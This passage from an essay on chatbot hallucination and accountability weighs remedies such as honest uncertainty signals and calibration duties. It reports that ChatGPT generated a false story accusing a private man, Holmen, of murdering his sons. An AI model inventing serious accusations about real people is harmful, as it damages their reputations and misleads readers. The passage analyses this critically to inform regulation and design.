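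Their remedies include systems that express uncertainty, more power for users, transparency, and oversight by several kinds of institution instead of one. Expressing uncertainty is the most practical of these, and it addresses the paradox by showing users which answers to check. It works only if the signal is reliable, because users get no warning when a model expresses high confidence in a wrong answer.

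Expressing uncertainty is also the wrong remedy for accusations. "Holmen may have murdered two of his sons" is more cautious than what ChatGPT generated, but it would harm him almost as much. He told noyb that his greatest fear is that someone could read the story and believe it, since some people think there is "no smoke without fire". A hedged accusation would still give those people a reason to suspect him. When a system has no source for a serious claim about a private person, it should abstain.

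The two academic positions are easier to combine than their titles suggest. A chatbot that states a guess as a fact misleads its user about how much support the answer has, even if the guess is right. A duty to aim at truth could therefore include a duty to show uncertainty honestly, and regulators could test compliance by comparing a system's stated confidence with how often it is right. Such a duty would also reduce the free-speech problem, since a provider could comply on a disputed question by reporting the dispute.
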